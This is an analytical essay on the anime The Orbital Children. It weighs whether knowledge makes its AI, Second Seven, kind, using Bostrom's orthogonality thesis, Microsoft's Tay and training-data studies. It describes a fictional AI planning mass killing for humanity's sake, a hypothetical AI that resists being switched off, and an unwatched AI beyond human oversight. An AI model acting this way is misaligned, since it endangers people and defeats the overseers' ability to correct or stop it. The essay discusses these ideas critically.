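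With Twelve's help, Toya raises his intelligence beyond the human level to look for a solution. He briefly thinks in eleven dimensions, as Second Seven does, and shares thoughts with countless parallel versions of himself. Konoha is about to leave her body and become part of the AI, which she believes is her destiny. Toya asks her to stay and change the future with him. She realises that Seven cannot predict everything, and she chooses to live. Meanwhile, Toya's uncle restarts her heart with a defibrillator.

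The rescue is weak evidence for Dupree and Jing's claim that the two children teach the AI empathy, though that may be what Iso intended. Toya wants Konoha to live, Konoha changes her mind, and an adult operates the defibrillator. Second Seven helps by letting Toya into a larger mind through Twelve, but Toya has to supply the reason for using it.

The contact does bring one lasting benefit. Toya and Konoha, who had depended on implants that only Seven understood, later develop better ones that let other children live safely in space. TV Tropes traces this to what Toya learned inside Second Seven.

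Henderson praises the rescue because it avoids the familiar inspirational story in which a disabled girl dies nobly so that everyone else can live. That is a good reason to admire the scene, but the rescue also makes Second Seven's indifference harder to overlook, because the people around Konoha apply the lesson about individuals while the AI that supposedly learned it does not.

### Whether knowledge makes a mind kinder

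Toya assumes that an AI that sees more of humanity will come to care about people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to doubt this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence, meaning roughly skill in finding ways to achieve one's goals, could in principle go with almost any final goal. A machine far more intelligent than any person could have calculating more digits of pi as its only final goal. It might learn everything about human suffering and use that knowledge only to stop people from switching it off.

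Bostrom's thesis implies that a well-informed AI could be cruel, not that it would be or even that this is likely. Minds that learn from human writing might tend to pick up human concerns along with the facts. But if Bostrom is right, the children cannot count on knowledge alone to make Second Seven kind.

The change of course does not refute him, because new facts can change a plan without changing its goal. Second Seven wanted to preserve humanity, and John Doe had led it to believe that this required mass killing. Once it learned of other ways, it could pursue the same goal without the killing. This is probably the best explanation of the scene, because it also accounts for the reply about Konoha. A mind that cares only about humanity as a whole can spare the Earth and still see no reason to save one girl.

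If so, the children were lucky that Second Seven's final goal was already compatible with human survival and that its mistake was about how to achieve it. If Second Seven had wanted the impact for its own sake, access to the internet might only have helped it aim the comet.

Toya's experience inside the AI also supports Bostrom. His intelligence rises far above the human level, yet he still wants Konoha to live. He and Second Seven can briefly think in the same way and still disagree completely about what matters.

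The final twist complicates the lesson further, because the children may have corrected a mistake that Second Seven wasn't making. If Seven planned everything, as the friends suspect, its successor may never have meant to kill anyone. Henderson takes the ending to suggest that only humans thought mass death was the answer, and TV Tropes reports a hint that the comet was too small to kill a third of humanity.

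### The comparison with a child

Konoha's argument is more convincing about children than about AI. Ogiue Maniax observes that adults cannot really control how children think, so it is better to give them information and trust their reasoning. But an AI's developers have much more control over what it learns and how they train it.

Lost in Anime makes the case more carefully. A good parent lets a child see the world as it is and trusts that earlier lessons will guide the child through it. But Second Seven's earlier lessons came from John Doe, its only parents, and nobody has taught it to tell a good argument from propaganda before it meets enormous quantities of both. A human child also usually has some capacity for affection, which a machine may lack. And parents can widen a child's world over many years, while the children on Anshin have to widen Second Seven's all at once, with a comet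 approaching.

The emergency makes the connection easier to defend as a gamble. If they did nothing, the comet would probably hit the Earth, and they had little time and no better plan. But the connection could have made things worse, because it gave Second Seven access to every computer network on Earth, and Second Seven had already disarmed a nuclear weapon from space. Even if the choice was right in that situation, it may not be a good rule for raising AIs.

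Dupree and Thomas doubt that it would work at all. They joke that in reality the AI would become "incredibly racist like the Microsoft bot". They mean Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and some of them set out to corrupt it, partly by getting it to repeat what they wrote. It was soon posting racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

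Tay is a better comparison for Second Seven before the connection than after it, because in both cases a small group with an agenda controlled much of the machine's input. Konoha could cite Tay as a reason to show an AI more of the world. Dupree and Thomas raise a stronger objection when they remark that the internet overrepresents people who spend their lives on it. Even with access to all of it, Second Seven would get a distorted picture of humanity, largely missing the people who say little online.

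Research on the training data of real language models gives some support to both sides. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li et al., 2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on ordinary web text mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, varying the forum's share from zero to 25%. The 4chan posts made the models more toxic at first, but also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. This made toxicity easier to suppress by adjusting the models' internal activity as they generated text. A share of about 10% worked best. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested the opposite approach, filtering material related to biological weapons out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' general abilities, and it made them resistant to up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of further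 training on the missing material. They could still use dangerous information when somebody included it in a prompt. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) varied the documents about AI in the training data of models of about the same size. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models' own behaviour worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

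Konoha is therefore partly right, since a model can benefit from training on ugly material. But the models trained on 4chan became less toxic than the others only after researchers steered them, and nobody does this for Second Seven. The results on biological weapons also suggest that the best policy depends on the subject, since an AI may need examples of insults to recognise them but doesn't need instructions for making a weapon.

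### What becomes of Second Seven

Sources disagree on whether Second Seven survives. Lost in Anime, which calls its more developed form "Infinite Seven", says it "effectively committed suicide" for humanity's sake. The comet that carried its circuits burns up, but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says Second Seven survives and becomes an order of magnitude more intelligent than the original. The message from deep space six months later supports this version, although TV Tropes calls the sender just "Seven".

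If Second Seven survived, a copy of it must have been running somewhere other than the comet. That would not be surprising, since the original Seven came back from a backup. It would make the sacrifice less impressive, because Second Seven may have lost only a computer when the comet burned. There would also now be an unrestricted AI far beyond the Earth, more powerful than the one that caused the Lunatic Seven incident. Nobody would be watching it, and the children trust it because of how it behaved during one crisis.

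### The ending and the missing scenes

Several critics find the last episodes hard to follow. The reviewer for Bubbleblabber's *English Dub Review* complains of technical jargon that "makes zero sense" and thinks the story feels unfinished and needed twelve episodes. The review *The Orbital Children (2022)* says the series sometimes rushes and sometimes stalls for long explanations, and that the ending ties everything up too neatly. Locksley disagrees, calling the conclusion very satisfying and the series never confusing.

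Critics have a different complaint about the scenes inside Second Seven. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction classes the series as hard science fiction, but finds some mysticism towards the end and a resolution that does not entirely engage. It also points out that an AI admits it doesn't quite understand the implants' quantum communication before explaining it. Henderson thinks the philosophical conversations inside Second Seven may strain belief. Eleven dimensions and parallel selves may be a reasonable way to picture a mind beyond human understanding, but they also let Iso avoid explaining what most needs explaining, which is how Second Seven goes from knowing about people to caring what happens to them.

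Some of this comes from the running time. Iso first tried to fit the story into a normal two-hour film. He has said that even at three hours he left out scenes of daily life in space before the accident, and several near the end that mattered to both the plot and the themes. Lost in Anime thinks the short format also helped, because it made the story clearer than *Den-noh Coil*.

The early cuts may have harmed the ending as much as the late ones. Sonicsenryaku, who commented on Lost in Anime's review, finds the rescue less moving than it should be because Toya and Konoha share too little screen time. The reviewer replies that much of their relationship is visible without words. But their bond is the best answer anyone gives to Second Seven's remark that Konoha's life is unimportant, and showing more of their ordinary days on the station would have strengthened it. Iso says he would love to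 release a director's cut if he gets the chance.
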